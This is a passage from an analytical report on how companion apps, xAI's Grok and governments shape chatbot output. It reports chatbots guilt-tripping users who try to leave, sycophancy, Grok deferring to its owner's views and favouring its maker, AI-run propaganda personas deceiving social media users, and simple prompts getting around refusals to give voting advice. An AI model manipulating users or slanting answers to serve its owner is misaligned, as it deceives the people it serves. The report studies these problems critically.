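People stayed about six times as long after the hint as after the neutral goodbye, but the difference was only 82 seconds. Part of that difference is unsurprising, because only the hint led people to expect another message. In a second experiment, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15.

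Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, while other tactics made people angry enough to answer back. People did not stay for enjoyment, and in the 250 continued conversations that De Freitas and colleagues read, 75% of them repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were just being polite to the chatbot. The pressure is visible, like the guilt trips that *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) cites as manipulation that isn't hidden.

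### Designed or learned?

De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the messages come from developers' instructions, training for engagement or some unplanned effect of training. They also don't know whether the companies were aware of the messages.

The clean record of Flourish suggests that design matters. Flourish is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and it was the only one of the six that sold no premium extras. But how the other five make money does not explain the differences among them. Chai, which carries advertisements, had the lowest rate of the five, less than half that of Replika, which carries none.

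The mix of tactics also fits poorly with a careful plan to keep people talking. A company that had tested these messages would presumably use the hint most often, but it made up only 16% of the manipulative replies. Complaints about leaving so soon were twice as common and held people for less than half as long. This doesn't rule out a plan, because guilt may work better on someone who has spent months with a companion than on a paid stranger.

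Imitation is another possible source. Human writing includes many jealous lovers and tearful partings, and a model playing a devoted girlfriend may write similar scenes without being rewarded for them. The researchers chatted with popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, and users create the characters on Character.ai. Whoever wrote a clingy character may have wanted a good story, and the app may have promoted it because people liked it. The three explanations can also all be true, since a model can learn clingy messages from human writing and then keep producing them because it is rewarded for engagement.

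### Does keeping an effect amount to choosing it?

A critic could say that if a company's managers see that guilt keeps people talking and leave it in place, they have chosen it, however it arose. Carroll and colleagues cite a similar view from the philosopher Marcia Baron, who argues that manipulators need only pursue an aim and be reckless about how they achieve it. A company that wants longer conversations and does not care what produces them would fit that description.

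However, managers may not see the effect. A chart of conversation lengths can show that people are staying longer, but somebody has to read the farewells to find out why. If ignorance were a complete excuse, companies would have an incentive not to look, so the critic's argument should also cover companies that had good reason to check. The makers of the five apps have had good reason since De Freitas and colleagues published their results in 2025.

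A company can know about its product's effect on people without intending it. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude sometimes confirms people's delusions, and the company continues to offer Claude. A drug company may likewise keep selling a hay fever tablet that makes people drowsy. It accepts the drowsiness but would gladly sell a tablet that didn't cause it. A company that profits from the side effect itself is in a different position, particularly if it could remove the effect and doesn't.

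By that standard, OpenAI did not choose flattery in April 2025, as it would have if it had kept its GPT-4o update because people liked it. It had already discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o, and releasing the update despite its testers' doubts looks careless. But it changed the system prompt on the night its staff recognised the problem and began restoring the old version the next day.

The case against the companion apps is stronger. Longer conversations can bring in money directly, and a remedy seems feasible. In a preliminary study, De Freitas and colleagues identified goodbyes accurately with a list of 60 common phrases. An app could do the same and answer each goodbye with a plain farewell. If a company knows about the messages and declines to do this, it is fair to say it has chosen to keep them, even if nobody planned them.

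Which farewells a company removes could tell us more about its motives than whether it removes any. In a final experiment, 1,137 people read one of the farewells and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. Pleas not to abandon the chatbot scored 70 out of 100 and pretending to hold the person back scored 74, compared with 46 for a neutral goodbye. The hint scored 43, no worse than the neutral goodbye, although it had kept people talking the longest. A company that cared about its users would remove both the guilt and the hints. One that cared only about revenue would have reason to remove the guilt, which drives customers away, and keep the hints. Repeating the audit on the same apps would show whether any company had done so.

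## Grok and its owner's politics

Outsiders can only guess what the managers of companion apps want, but Elon Musk is more open about what he wants from Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI. When he dislikes one of its political answers, he often complains about it on X, the social network he also owns, and promises a change. Grok replies publicly when X users tag it in a public thread, so anyone can see whether the answer then changes. This makes Grok the best documented case of a widely used chatbot whose owner pushed it toward particular political answers.

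### Four episodes in 2025

In early 2025, Grok was naming Elon Musk and Donald Trump among the main spreaders of misinformation on X. In February, users discovered that Grok's system prompt now included an instruction to disregard "sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation" (quoted in *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper, 2026). Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI had made the change without approval, and the company removed the instruction. But in tests in April, Grok still wasn't repeating its criticism of the two men, although xAI said the prompt had not changed (*xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses*, The Decoder, 2025). The company may have been adjusting Grok in another way, such as further training.

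At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone at xAI changed the prompt again. Grok began to bring up a "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory that Musk, who was born there, had repeatedly amplified. It did this when people asked about a picture of a dog, a baseball player's salary, or how many times HBO had renamed its streaming service. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI said the change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and had violated the company's policies and values. The company promised to publish its system prompts, require a review before employees could change them, and have a team monitor Grok around the clock. It did not say what had happened to the person responsible.

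On 15 May, Grok also cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggests this was a side effect of the altered prompt, which reportedly told Grok to be sceptical of mainstream narratives. That is hard to confirm, since xAI never published the altered version.

The third episode began in June, when Grok answered that since 2016, right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence. The answer was correct, according to the NPR report *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, published by Michigan Public, but Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to change it. On the weekend of 4 July, xAI added instructions for Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect",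 provided they were well substantiated.

By Tuesday 8 July, Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler", repeating stereotypes about Jews and recommending Adolf Hitler as the person to deal with "anti-white hate". Some neo-Nazi users were goading it into saying worse. That day xAI removed the line about politically incorrect claims, and Grok stopped posting text replies.

In a statement on 15 July, reproduced by the programmer Willison (2025), xAI said that people had asked the newly released Grok 4 for its surname. It had none, so it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. xAI blamed the original outburst on the prompt, including a line describing Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison could not find that line in the history of the prompts xAI had published. So despite its promise of openness in May, xAI had not given outsiders a reliable record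 of the instructions it gave Grok.

Users of Grok 4 also noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. When someone asked for a one-word answer on whether it supported Israel or Palestine, it first went through Musk's posts on the subject. According to an AFP report on SpaceDaily, when asked about New York's mayoral election, it checked the polls, then Musk's posts, and then warned that one candidate's proposals might conflict with "Elon's vision". In most of AFP's tests, it did not mention Musk.

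xAI said that nobody had planned this. By its account, Grok reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own but that, as xAI's product, it should find out what the company or Musk thought. The company added a line telling Grok to rely on its own analysis instead. The explanation is plausible, because a model with information about its owner could treat a question about its own views as one about the owner's. If it is right, Grok deferred to Musk as a side effect, without being instructed to.

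### How one edit reaches every answer

In *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), the programmer Lucas Hansen explains that changing the system prompt immediately changes the model's behaviour, because every conversation starts with that prompt.

Suppose a chatbot begins 70% of its answers about strikes with a newspaper's account of events. Adding a sentence to its instructions saying that the media are biased might lower that to 40%, and the rest of each changed answer would follow from its new opening. Over a million such questions, the added sentence would change the openings of about 300,000 answers.

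People noticed the May edit within hours because it affected public replies to questions unrelated to South Africa, including one about baseball. Readers could see something was wrong without knowing any South African history. An edit that only changed the emphasis of answers about taxes would be much harder to spot, because each user would have no other answer to compare theirs with, and chatbots vary their wording anyway. The known episodes may therefore be only the most obvious ones.

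Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, adapted a statistical test that could catch subtler edits. An auditor asks a chatbot the same general questions many times on two dates. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compares the averages for the two dates. It then repeatedly shuffles the answers between the dates. If the real averages differ by more than nearly all the shuffled ones do, the test flags a change. The researchers tried this on Grok 4's published prompt and a version they had altered to favour a conservative Christian worldview. The test flagged all 37 comparisons between the two versions and none of the 13 in which the prompt stayed the same.

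The test also worked when researchers told other models to let a conspiracy theory influence their answers without mentioning it. But even a typing error in the prompt can set it off. An auditor can use the test to decide when to look, but someone still has to read the answers to find out whether they have moved left or right.

### Answers that moved after complaints

The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes a more direct test. Reporters at the New York Times asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, using system prompts that xAI had given Grok on different dates.

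Under the 16 May prompt, Grok declined to answer when asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under the 6 July prompt, written after Musk complained, it answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents. On 8 July it answered that the number of genders was "potentially infinite", but by 11 July its answer was two. WUSF (2025) reports another change. When asked about the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Grok had answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and the answer became low fertility rates, one of his favourite causes.

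By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, mainly those about government and the economy. But FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) notes that about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. According to heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"*, the first update after the "MechaHitler" posts pushed the answers sharply to the left, and xAI reversed this within days.

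The Times also tested a version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses without these instructions. Its answers were much more neutral, similar to ChatGPT's or Gemini's, so Grok's slant on X came largely from the instructions. I doubt the sequence of complaint, promise, edit and changed answer was an accident. But some answers moved left, which suggests that xAI had much less control over the results than over the instructions.

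### Musk's case for correcting a bias

Musk says he wants to correct a left-wing bias in other chatbots and build one that seeks the truth. When xAI released a test version of Grok 4.20 in early 2026, a spokesperson told Fox News that it was the only "non-woke" AI and gave unfiltered answers based on evidence. Musk praised it as the only chatbot that didn't equivocate when asked whether America is on stolen land. Grok answered no, while ChatGPT and Claude answered yes and Gemini called the matter complex.

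His complaint has some basis. Kröger and Barkett list studies that found left-leaning views on social issues in language models, and later tests of rival chatbots mostly found the same. If a model starts out left of centre, pushing it to the right could make its answers fairer. An owner is also entitled to think that newspapers are biased and to build a product for people who agree.

That aim doesn't explain everything xAI did, though. Hiding sources that criticise Musk doesn't correct a political bias elsewhere in the model. Musk disliked the answer about political violence, but it was accurate. Replacing a flat yes with a flat no just gives users a different slant. A company that wanted balance could have the chatbot present both cases.

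OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT has much bias to correct, and told Fox News that fewer than 0.01% of responses in real use show any detectable political bias. That figure isn't comparable with results from tests consisting only of political questions, since most people presumably ask about other things.

### Two tests and two pictures of Grok

In June 2026, the Washington Post put political questions to six chatbots and recorded whether each answer gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the results:

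| Model | Company | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 80% |
| V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 70% |
| Arya | Gab | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | xAI | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 7% |

Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but still leaned left more often than right. Gemini presented both sides in 93% of its answers and Claude in 57%. The Decoder cautions that sorting answers into left and right can mislead, because on some topics the right-leaning position conflicts with the scientific consensus.

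Four months later, Grok seemed to behave differently in a test by the research studio Convovo. Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races for Congress and governor, and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92% of its answers, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97%, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*. The two models agreed in fewer than one race in ten.

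OpenAI objected that Convovo had used the interface for software developers and required the model to make a recommendation, whereas the ChatGPT app declines to tell people how to vote. The Grok app also declined. Tapan Parikh, who led the study, replied that simple prompts got around those refusals and produced largely the same picks. Grok's developer, by then called SpaceXAI, did not comment in time for publication, according to UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats*.

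The two tests required different kinds of answers. A chatbot discussing a wealth tax can give some weight to each side, but a forced choice records only which side it picks. A model that slightly preferred the Republican in nine races out of ten would score 90%, the same as one that strongly preferred him in those races. The Post and Convovo also tested different versions of Grok, and the company may have changed it between the tests.

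Web search probably matters more. Parikh repeated 30 of the races with search turned off, and GPT still picked 24 Democrats and one Republican. Grok refused to choose in 27 races and picked Democrats in the other three. Grok's tendency to pick Republicans seems to have come from its search results, while GPT's tendency to pick Democrats was already in its weights. With search on, Grok cited posts on X in 41% of its answers, a Christian conservative voter guide in 39%, and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. It searched more for immigration, taxes and crime, while GPT searched more for healthcare and abortion.

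So training may have given Grok a mild left lean that its searches can outweigh. This fits an earlier anecdote from November 2025, when the conservative outlet PJ Media complained that Grok recommended Democrats to people who showed it sample ballots.

The search results don't show who chose the direction. A designer can steer a model by influencing where it searches, just as Anthropic's experimental agent steered analysts through their choice of method. Every request to Grok also included about 1,240 tokens, or pieces of words, that the researchers couldn't read or remove. These tokens might have contained a list of favoured sources or only routine instructions for using the search tool. Grok's use of X has an innocent explanation, since the same man owns both.

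### A shared lean and a narrow exception

Six rival companies are unlikely to have planned the same political lean. Gab, a right-wing social network, advertises its chatbot Arya as built on conservative principles, yet Arya gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones, which Gab can hardly have wanted. The Decoder suggests that Grok learned from the same data as its rivals, or even from their outputs. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) lends this some support by finding that Grok 4.3 and a small OpenAI model both leaned toward urgent action on climate change and toward Ukraine in its war with Russia.

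The sources available to an AI model can give it a political lean that no company could plausibly want. During Japan's election in February 2026, researchers gave five AI models left-leaning policy positions, and all five recommended the Japanese Communist Party. Stanford APARC's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* attributes the results to which sources the models could access.

In the Post's test, Grok leaned left on many subjects but gave only right-leaning arguments on trans rights, which matches Musk's public position. Shared training data can't easily explain why one model differs from its rivals on the very subject its owner cares about, and The Decoder infers that someone intervened. Grok's changed answer about genders in July 2025 supports that inference, because it followed an edit to the prompt.

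This inference is limited because Musk has published opinions on so many subjects that an unusual answer could match one by chance, and Grok 4's searches show that a model can pick up its owner's views without being told to. A dated complaint or a known edit is much stronger evidence than a match alone. The other companies may still bear some responsibility for the lean their models share, since Gemini's results suggest that developers can reduce it.

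Musk launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok, in October 2025. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared its biographies of 1,614 American politicians with Wikipedia's. Nine in ten of the Republican biographies read as if a more conservative author had written them, compared with about half of the Democratic ones. This difference does not establish that Grokipedia favours Musk's party, because the most liberal politicians' biographies had moved to the left, and Republicans whose races Musk's political group had spent money on got no detectable extra help. Koch and Posztos suggest that the model may write about each politician in the voice of their supporters.

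Finke and Casper tested for a different kind of favouritism, towards a model's own maker. They asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. A score of 1 would mean that a model always defended its own maker and always condemned the others. xAI's Grok models showed the most favouritism, scoring 0.15, but DeepSeek's (0.08), Anthropic's (0.05) and OpenAI's (0.04) showed it too. Models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no clear favouritism. The companies may have intended this bias, but it could also come from training on flattering internal documents.

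### Do users follow the chatbot's lean?

People can adopt a chatbot's political lean even when it conflicts with their own politics. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Republicans who talked with a liberal-leaning model supported a conservative position less than Republicans who talked with a neutral model. On some topics, though, the liberal model did not persuade anyone.

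In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), people discussed Trump and Joe Biden with models that tended to favour Biden. Of 312 Trump supporters, 58 became less favourable to Trump, by 16.4 points on average. Of 66 people who had leaned toward neither candidate, 16 moved toward Biden and two toward Trump. Most people in both groups did not move toward Biden. Some Trump supporters complained about the models' slant.

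Grok's public replies may have less influence than the attention they attract suggests. *Asking Grok (2026)* found that most people who tag Grok on X do so only once, and that its replies reach limited audiences. Few Americans ask any chatbot how to vote. In a Pew survey that IBTimes UK cites, 8% of adults had used a chatbot for election information, and 40% of those wanted help deciding. That is about 3% of all adults, which is still enough to matter in a close race.

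Musk's openness about his politics may also weaken Grok's influence on people who disagree with him. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that warning people about a model's political bias made it less persuasive, whereas labelling messages as AI-written had done little to reduce persuasion in earlier experiments. The warning shown to Republicans mentioned left-leaning training data and Sam Altman's donations to Democrats. Democrats who know that Musk owns Grok have already had a similar warning, unlike people who believe a chatbot is neutral when it has a lean, whether from its owner's orders or its training data.

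## Governments that shape what people read and what models learn

Elon Musk could change Grok because he owned the company that made it. A government can influence what people hear from AI without owning a developer. It can pay a firm to spread propaganda with a language model's help, or order chatbot companies to withhold certain answers. Its news outlets can even affect models built abroad, because developers train those models on text from the web. Most of the evidence on these methods concerns China.

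### What GoLaxy offers

In April 2025, a colleague sent Brett Goldstein, a former Pentagon official at Vanderbilt University, a link to some files in Mandarin. He pasted chunks of them into a language model to find out what they were, according to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*. They were 399 pages of internal documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company with nearly 1,000 employees. An employee unhappy about pay and working conditions appears to have leaked them, according to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025). Most are undated, and most of the dated ones are from 2020, 2022 and 2023. Goldstein studied them with Brett Benson, a political scientist who speaks Mandarin, and the two have since made the archive public in *The GoLaxy Documents*.

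GoLaxy advertises public sentiment analysis for companies and the Chinese government. In the documents, it also promotes a product called the Smart Propaganda System, or GoPro.

GoPro begins by collecting what people post. GoLaxy claims to gather 1.8 million articles a day from the Chinese app WeChat, along with four million posts from X, 10,000 from Facebook and tens of millions of items from Weibo, a Chinese social network. Goldstein and Benson explain in *The era of A.I. propaganda has arrived, and America must act* (2025), an essay reprinted in The Salt Lake Tribune, that GoPro uses this material to build profiles of people's values, beliefs, emotional tendencies and weak points. It then creates *personas*, invented users with their own accounts, which like posts, comment and join conversations. AI writes their messages and adapts them to the target's tone and interests.

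Suppose a nurse in Taipei complains online about hospital waiting times and never mentions China. The system might pose as another nurse, sympathise with her for several weeks, and then start blaming the ruling party.

Social media companies try to find and remove fake accounts. Ohlberg (2026) reports in *Outsourcing Influence* that each of GoLaxy's personas therefore posts from a single device with a stable internet address and keeps to the hours of one time zone. This makes the personas harder to detect, but running many of them takes more effort.

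GoLaxy's detailed profiles may be less useful than they sound, since personal information made the models only slightly more convincing in the British experiments on political persuasion. Profiles could still help a propagandist decide whom to approach.

### Targets in Hong Kong, Taiwan and the United States

In 2020, China imposed a national security law that cracked down on dissent in Hong Kong. According to the documents, GoLaxy searched 180,000 Hong Kong Twitter accounts, identified thousands of participants and opinion leaders, and used fake profiles to "correct" what it regarded as lies about the law.

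Before Taiwan's 2024 election, the company had profiles of more than 5,000 accounts belonging to Taiwanese people. It also had charts of government institutions that recorded each institution's attitude to China and GPS coordinates. In December 2023, it recommended messages that would exploit divisions among voters and damage the Democratic Progressive Party, which opposes China's claim to the island. It is unclear whether the company ever wrote or distributed such messages.

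GoLaxy claims to have profiles of 117 current and former members of the US Congress, more than 2,000 other American public figures, and 4,000 right-wing influencers and supporters of Donald Trump. All the members of Congress named in the documents are Republicans. Former US officials told The New York Times that they had seen no evidence of a GoLaxy campaign in the United States. The profiles may have a more ordinary use, since American officials have long believed that China tracks where US politicians stand on issues it cares about.

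GoLaxy denies nearly all of this. It told the newspaper that it had not built a bot network or a psychological profiling tool, had not worked on Hong Kong or elections, and was not affiliated with any government body. But after the reporters contacted it, the company began removing references to its national security work from its website. The deletions make its claim of independence hard to believe, although they don't prove that it ran the campaigns.

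### A clear purpose and an unmeasured effect

The documents are good evidence of what GoLaxy wanted to do, and more direct than outsiders usually get. They show whose opinions it hoped to change and in which direction. The company promised that GoPro would help to "amplify China's voice".

The archive is poor evidence that GoLaxy's GoPro system worked. It contains no conversations between a persona and a target. GoLaxy boasts that GoPro "has already produced certain political effects in relevant state departments", which could mean only that its customers liked it. During the pandemic, the company used fake Facebook accounts to spread Musk's praise of China's Covid policy, but public opposition still forced the government to abandon the policy. In Taiwan, the Democratic Progressive Party stayed in power but in a weaker position, and experts disagree about whether GoLaxy contributed to that.

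Goldstein and Benson call this kind of propaganda "operational". Benson argues in Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived; Vanderbilt experts call for action* that cost, scale and human labour no longer limit it, but the documents don't support so strong a conclusion. Ohlberg notes that GoLaxy was short of money and struggled to create fake personas on Facebook, and that researchers found its fake accounts at an early stage of development. Most systems in the industry still depend on human operators. Max Lesser, a threat analyst quoted in Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push*, says AI can help influence operations, but that it is unclear whether AI increases their impact.

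A company that sells influence also has a reason to exaggerate it. Cambridge Analytica's parent company advertised more than 5,000 pieces of data on each of 230 million American adults. Britain's Information Commissioner reported in October 2020 that this may have been an exaggeration. The Commissioner also found that the company had mostly used well-known methods, that its predictions about new people were probably much less accurate than its tests suggested, and that some of its staff were sceptical. Still, the US Federal Trade Commission found in 2019 that the company had collected Facebook users' data by deception. GoLaxy could likewise have planned to manipulate people while overestimating its ability to do so.

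### Who wants the propaganda

GoLaxy seems to take its direction from both the state and the market. Benson and Goldstein (2026) explain in *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* that the state-owned Chinese Academy of Sciences develops technology and spins off companies to sell it to state institutions. GoLaxy is one of these companies, as is Geedge Networks, which makes a commercial version of the system that censors China's internet. GoLaxy's chairman is also deputy director of the institute it came from, and a state-controlled supercomputing firm has invested in it. Current and former US officials believe the Communist Party ultimately controls the company, even if the government doesn't direct its daily work.

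Most of the demand is domestic. According to Ohlberg, a 2016 central directive made government units at every level responsible for reacting quickly when public anger spreads online. Officials who fail to contain it can damage their careers, so courts, hospitals and tax offices now pay companies to monitor what people write about them. Many of these companies also sell software for organising human commenters. Party leaders may want to prevent unrest, but a local official who buys such a system may mainly want to keep his job, and the company selling it wants the contract.

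GoLaxy's system is a plain attempt to steer people, and the language model is only a tool for writing to them. The same accounts can also restrict what people find out. They can silence people without changing anyone's mind, by flooding a discussion at a sensitive moment or by reporting a critic's posts in large numbers until a platform removes them.

### State news in the training data

A government's influence on AI can also reach people who never encounter a fake account. In *Nature*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, examined whether state propaganda affects chatbots made by companies that the state doesn't control. They divided the question among six studies:

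| Study | What the researchers did | Main result | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searched a public training dataset for Chinese state text | 1.64% of Chinese documents matched | The text is in data of the kind developers use |
| 2 | Gave commercial models the first half of state phrases | Models completed 3% to almost 10% | The models probably trained on the text |
| 3 | Trained a small model on more state news | Its answers became more favourable to China's government | Cause and effect, in that model |
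| 4 | Asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and English | Answers to Chinese questions were more favourable | The language matters, but not why |
| 5 | Repeated this with questions from real users | The same pattern | The difference also appears in ordinary use |
| 6 | Compared 37 countries | Answers were more favourable where the press was less free | A correlation |

For the first study, Waight and colleagues collected 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government. They added 198,872 articles from an app that teaches the political ideas of Xi Jinping, China's leader. They then looked for copies of this text in a public dataset of web pages by counting the five-word sequences that two documents shared. If no sequence occurs twice in the same document, their measure of similarity is

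sequences in common ÷ √(sequences in one document × sequences in the other)

Two documents with 500 sequences each and 100 in common would score 0.2, which was the lowest score that counted as a match.

About 3.1 million Chinese documents matched. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of the text had spread by copying. Removing every official site from a training dataset would therefore leave most of it in.

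Waight and colleagues point out that the matches outnumber pages from Chinese-language Wikipedia by 41 to one. That comparison is uneven because it counts copies of state text anywhere on the web, but only counts Wikipedia text on Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers also searched for copies of Wikipedia text, the ratio was 12 to one, which is still large.

Commercial developers don't publish their training data and might have filtered such text out. In the second study, researchers therefore tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic for signs that they had memorized it. They chose 20-word phrases typical of state media, gave each model the first ten words and checked whether it could produce the rest almost exactly. The models completed these phrases at least as often as common phrases from other Chinese web pages.

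### Adding propaganda to a model

A model could memorise state media without adopting its views. To test whether the text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues trained copies of Llama 2 on different Chinese texts. Llama 2's original training had included very little Chinese. One copy received government-scripted news articles, another received unscripted articles from state-controlled media with similar topics and dates, and a third received ordinary web pages. All the copies then received the same training in following instructions.

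The researchers asked each copy 144 questions about China and had GPT-4o judge whether its answer or the original model's was more favourable to the Chinese government. If the extra training had made no difference, each would have given the more favourable answer about half the time. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the copy did so nearly 80% of the time when asked in Chinese.

The original model, for example, called China an autocratic country. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, it answered that China was a democratic country whose socialist system reflected "people's democracy". The copy trained on ordinary web pages still called China autocratic, but its answers overall also became more favourable. These results suggest that any Chinese text shifts the model's answers somewhat and that scripted news shifts them further.

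This is the only one of the six studies that shows state media changing a model's answers, but it can't show how large the effect would be in a commercial model. Llama 2 received the articles at the end of its training, when new text tends to have the most influence, whereas they may appear at any stage of a commercial model's training, among trillions of other words.

### The same question in two languages

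The extra training had its strongest effects in Chinese and in languages that share characters with it, such as Japanese. So if state media had also influenced commercial models, those models' answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English.

Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages. They translated the answers so that each pair appeared in a single language, and nine research assistants judged which was more favourable without knowing which language each question had been asked in. On average, 75.3% of them picked the answer to the question asked in Chinese. When the questions were not about China, the figure was 52.8%, no different from guessing.

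Using AI models as judges, the researchers found the same pattern in other commercial models, and it was stronger in larger ones. The answer to the Chinese question won 72.6% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 84% for GPT-4o. It also won on questions that people had actually asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

This comparison shows that the language of a question changes the answer, since everything else about the question stayed the same. It doesn't show that state media are the reason. People writing in Chinese might think better of their government than people writing in English do, or avoid criticising it for fear of punishment. But several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, and not about Britain or the United States, which supports the researchers' explanation. A habit of politeness toward governments would have helped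 all four countries, although Chinese text in general might favour Russia and North Korea too.

### Thirty-seven countries

In the last study, Waight and colleagues looked for the same pattern across 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language. In such countries, a government's control of the press should affect much of the text in that language. They asked four models about each country's leaders and institutions in the national language and in English. The less free a country's press, the more often the answer in its national language was more favourable than the one in English. In the countries with the freest press, some models were slightly more critical in the national language, perhaps because local journalists report more on their own government's failings.

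Countries without a free press also differ in other ways that could affect a model, such as how much people write online and on what subjects. The pattern did not appear when the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same 37 languages, which rules out one simple alternative explanation. But they could not vary press freedom itself, so the result is a correlation.

The study took so long to publish that companies had retired the models in it. The researchers repeated the work on newer ones, and Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* reports that the pattern also held for GPT-5.5 in 38 countries. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, reports on his website, solomonmg, that the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers in current models is −0.89 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). The newer models had also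 memorised more phrases from state media than the old ones.

The six studies show that a person asking in Vietnamese or Turkmen may get a more favorable account of the government than one asking in English. None of them measured how the answers affected readers. The earlier experiments on persuasion make it plausible that such answers influence opinions, but nobody has tested this whole process.

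### Influence that was meant for readers

Waight and colleagues think the effect on models has so far been "indirect and unintentional". The governments paid for newspapers and websites to spread propaganda to human readers, and most of this text dates from before chatbots were popular. The developers didn't intend the effect either. They needed a great deal of text, and state media publish theirs for free.

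AI does change how propaganda reaches people. Readers of a government newspaper can see who published it, but a chatbot's answer usually doesn't show where its information came from. "Large language models separate the message from the messenger," Brandon Stewart, another of the researchers, said in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026).

Independent publishers may have unintentionally made the imbalance worse. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, found 118 million articles from state-backed media in datasets that developers use for training. They distinguished broadcasters with editorial independence, such as the BBC, from outlets under government control, such as Russia's RT. Between 2013 and 2025, controlled outlets' share of the English pages rose from 39% to 93%. The last steep rise happened mainly because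 independent outlets had blocked the programs that collect web pages.

State-backed media of both kinds made up only 0.36% of all English pages in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025, so controlled outlets' share of all English pages rose only from about 0.14% to 0.18%. The rise in their share of state-backed pages also depends on how outlets are classified. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 labels to every year, and those labels count broadcasters funded by the US government as controlled. With the 2022 labels, the share rose from 33% to 82%. English-language models have plenty of other text to learn from, but models in smaller languages have less. State-backed media account for 17.8% of Uyghur pages and 7.8% of Belarusian ones, and more than half of those pages come from controlled outlets.

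Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so state media can influence them without being in their training data. When Li and colleagues gave models a country's state media to read before asking about a territorial dispute, the answers moved toward that country's claims. Articles in English, which governments publish for foreign readers, had the strongest effect. A government that wanted to influence chatbots might find it easier to publish such articles than to wait for companies to train new models. In Good Authority, the researchers on the *Nature* study write that they have no evidence that governments tried to influence models in the past, but that they expect governments to try in future.

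### China's rules for chatbots

The Chinese government deliberately tries to shape the models that its own companies make. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes the "Interim Measures" on generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values". It bans content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity and social stability. Under Article 17, any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before release. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, said 238 services completed this process in 2024.

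The stated aims are broader than censorship. According to Pan and Xu, the Measures also seek to encourage innovation and protect privacy and public safety, as AI rules in other countries do. Defense One reports that Liu Pengyu, a spokesperson for China's embassy in Washington, said China's approach balances development with security. Some of this is surely sincere, since the government wants a successful AI industry. But the political restrictions are written into the law, so we don't have to infer them from how chatbots behave.

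To enforce the rules, the regulator ran a campaign against the abuse of AI between April and July 2025. It reported that the company BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources, and that 360 and another firm had become better at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content.

### What Chinese models won't discuss

Pan and Xu tested how models from inside and outside China handle 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the questions from events that Chinese censors had suppressed, human rights reports and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and put each one to every model 100 times. These are the shares of questions in Chinese that the models refused:

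| Model | Where its developer is based | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | China | 60% |
| DeepSeek | China | 36% |
| Ernie Bot | China | 32% |
| ChatGLM | China | 10% |
| Llama 2 and GPT models | United States | 0–3% |

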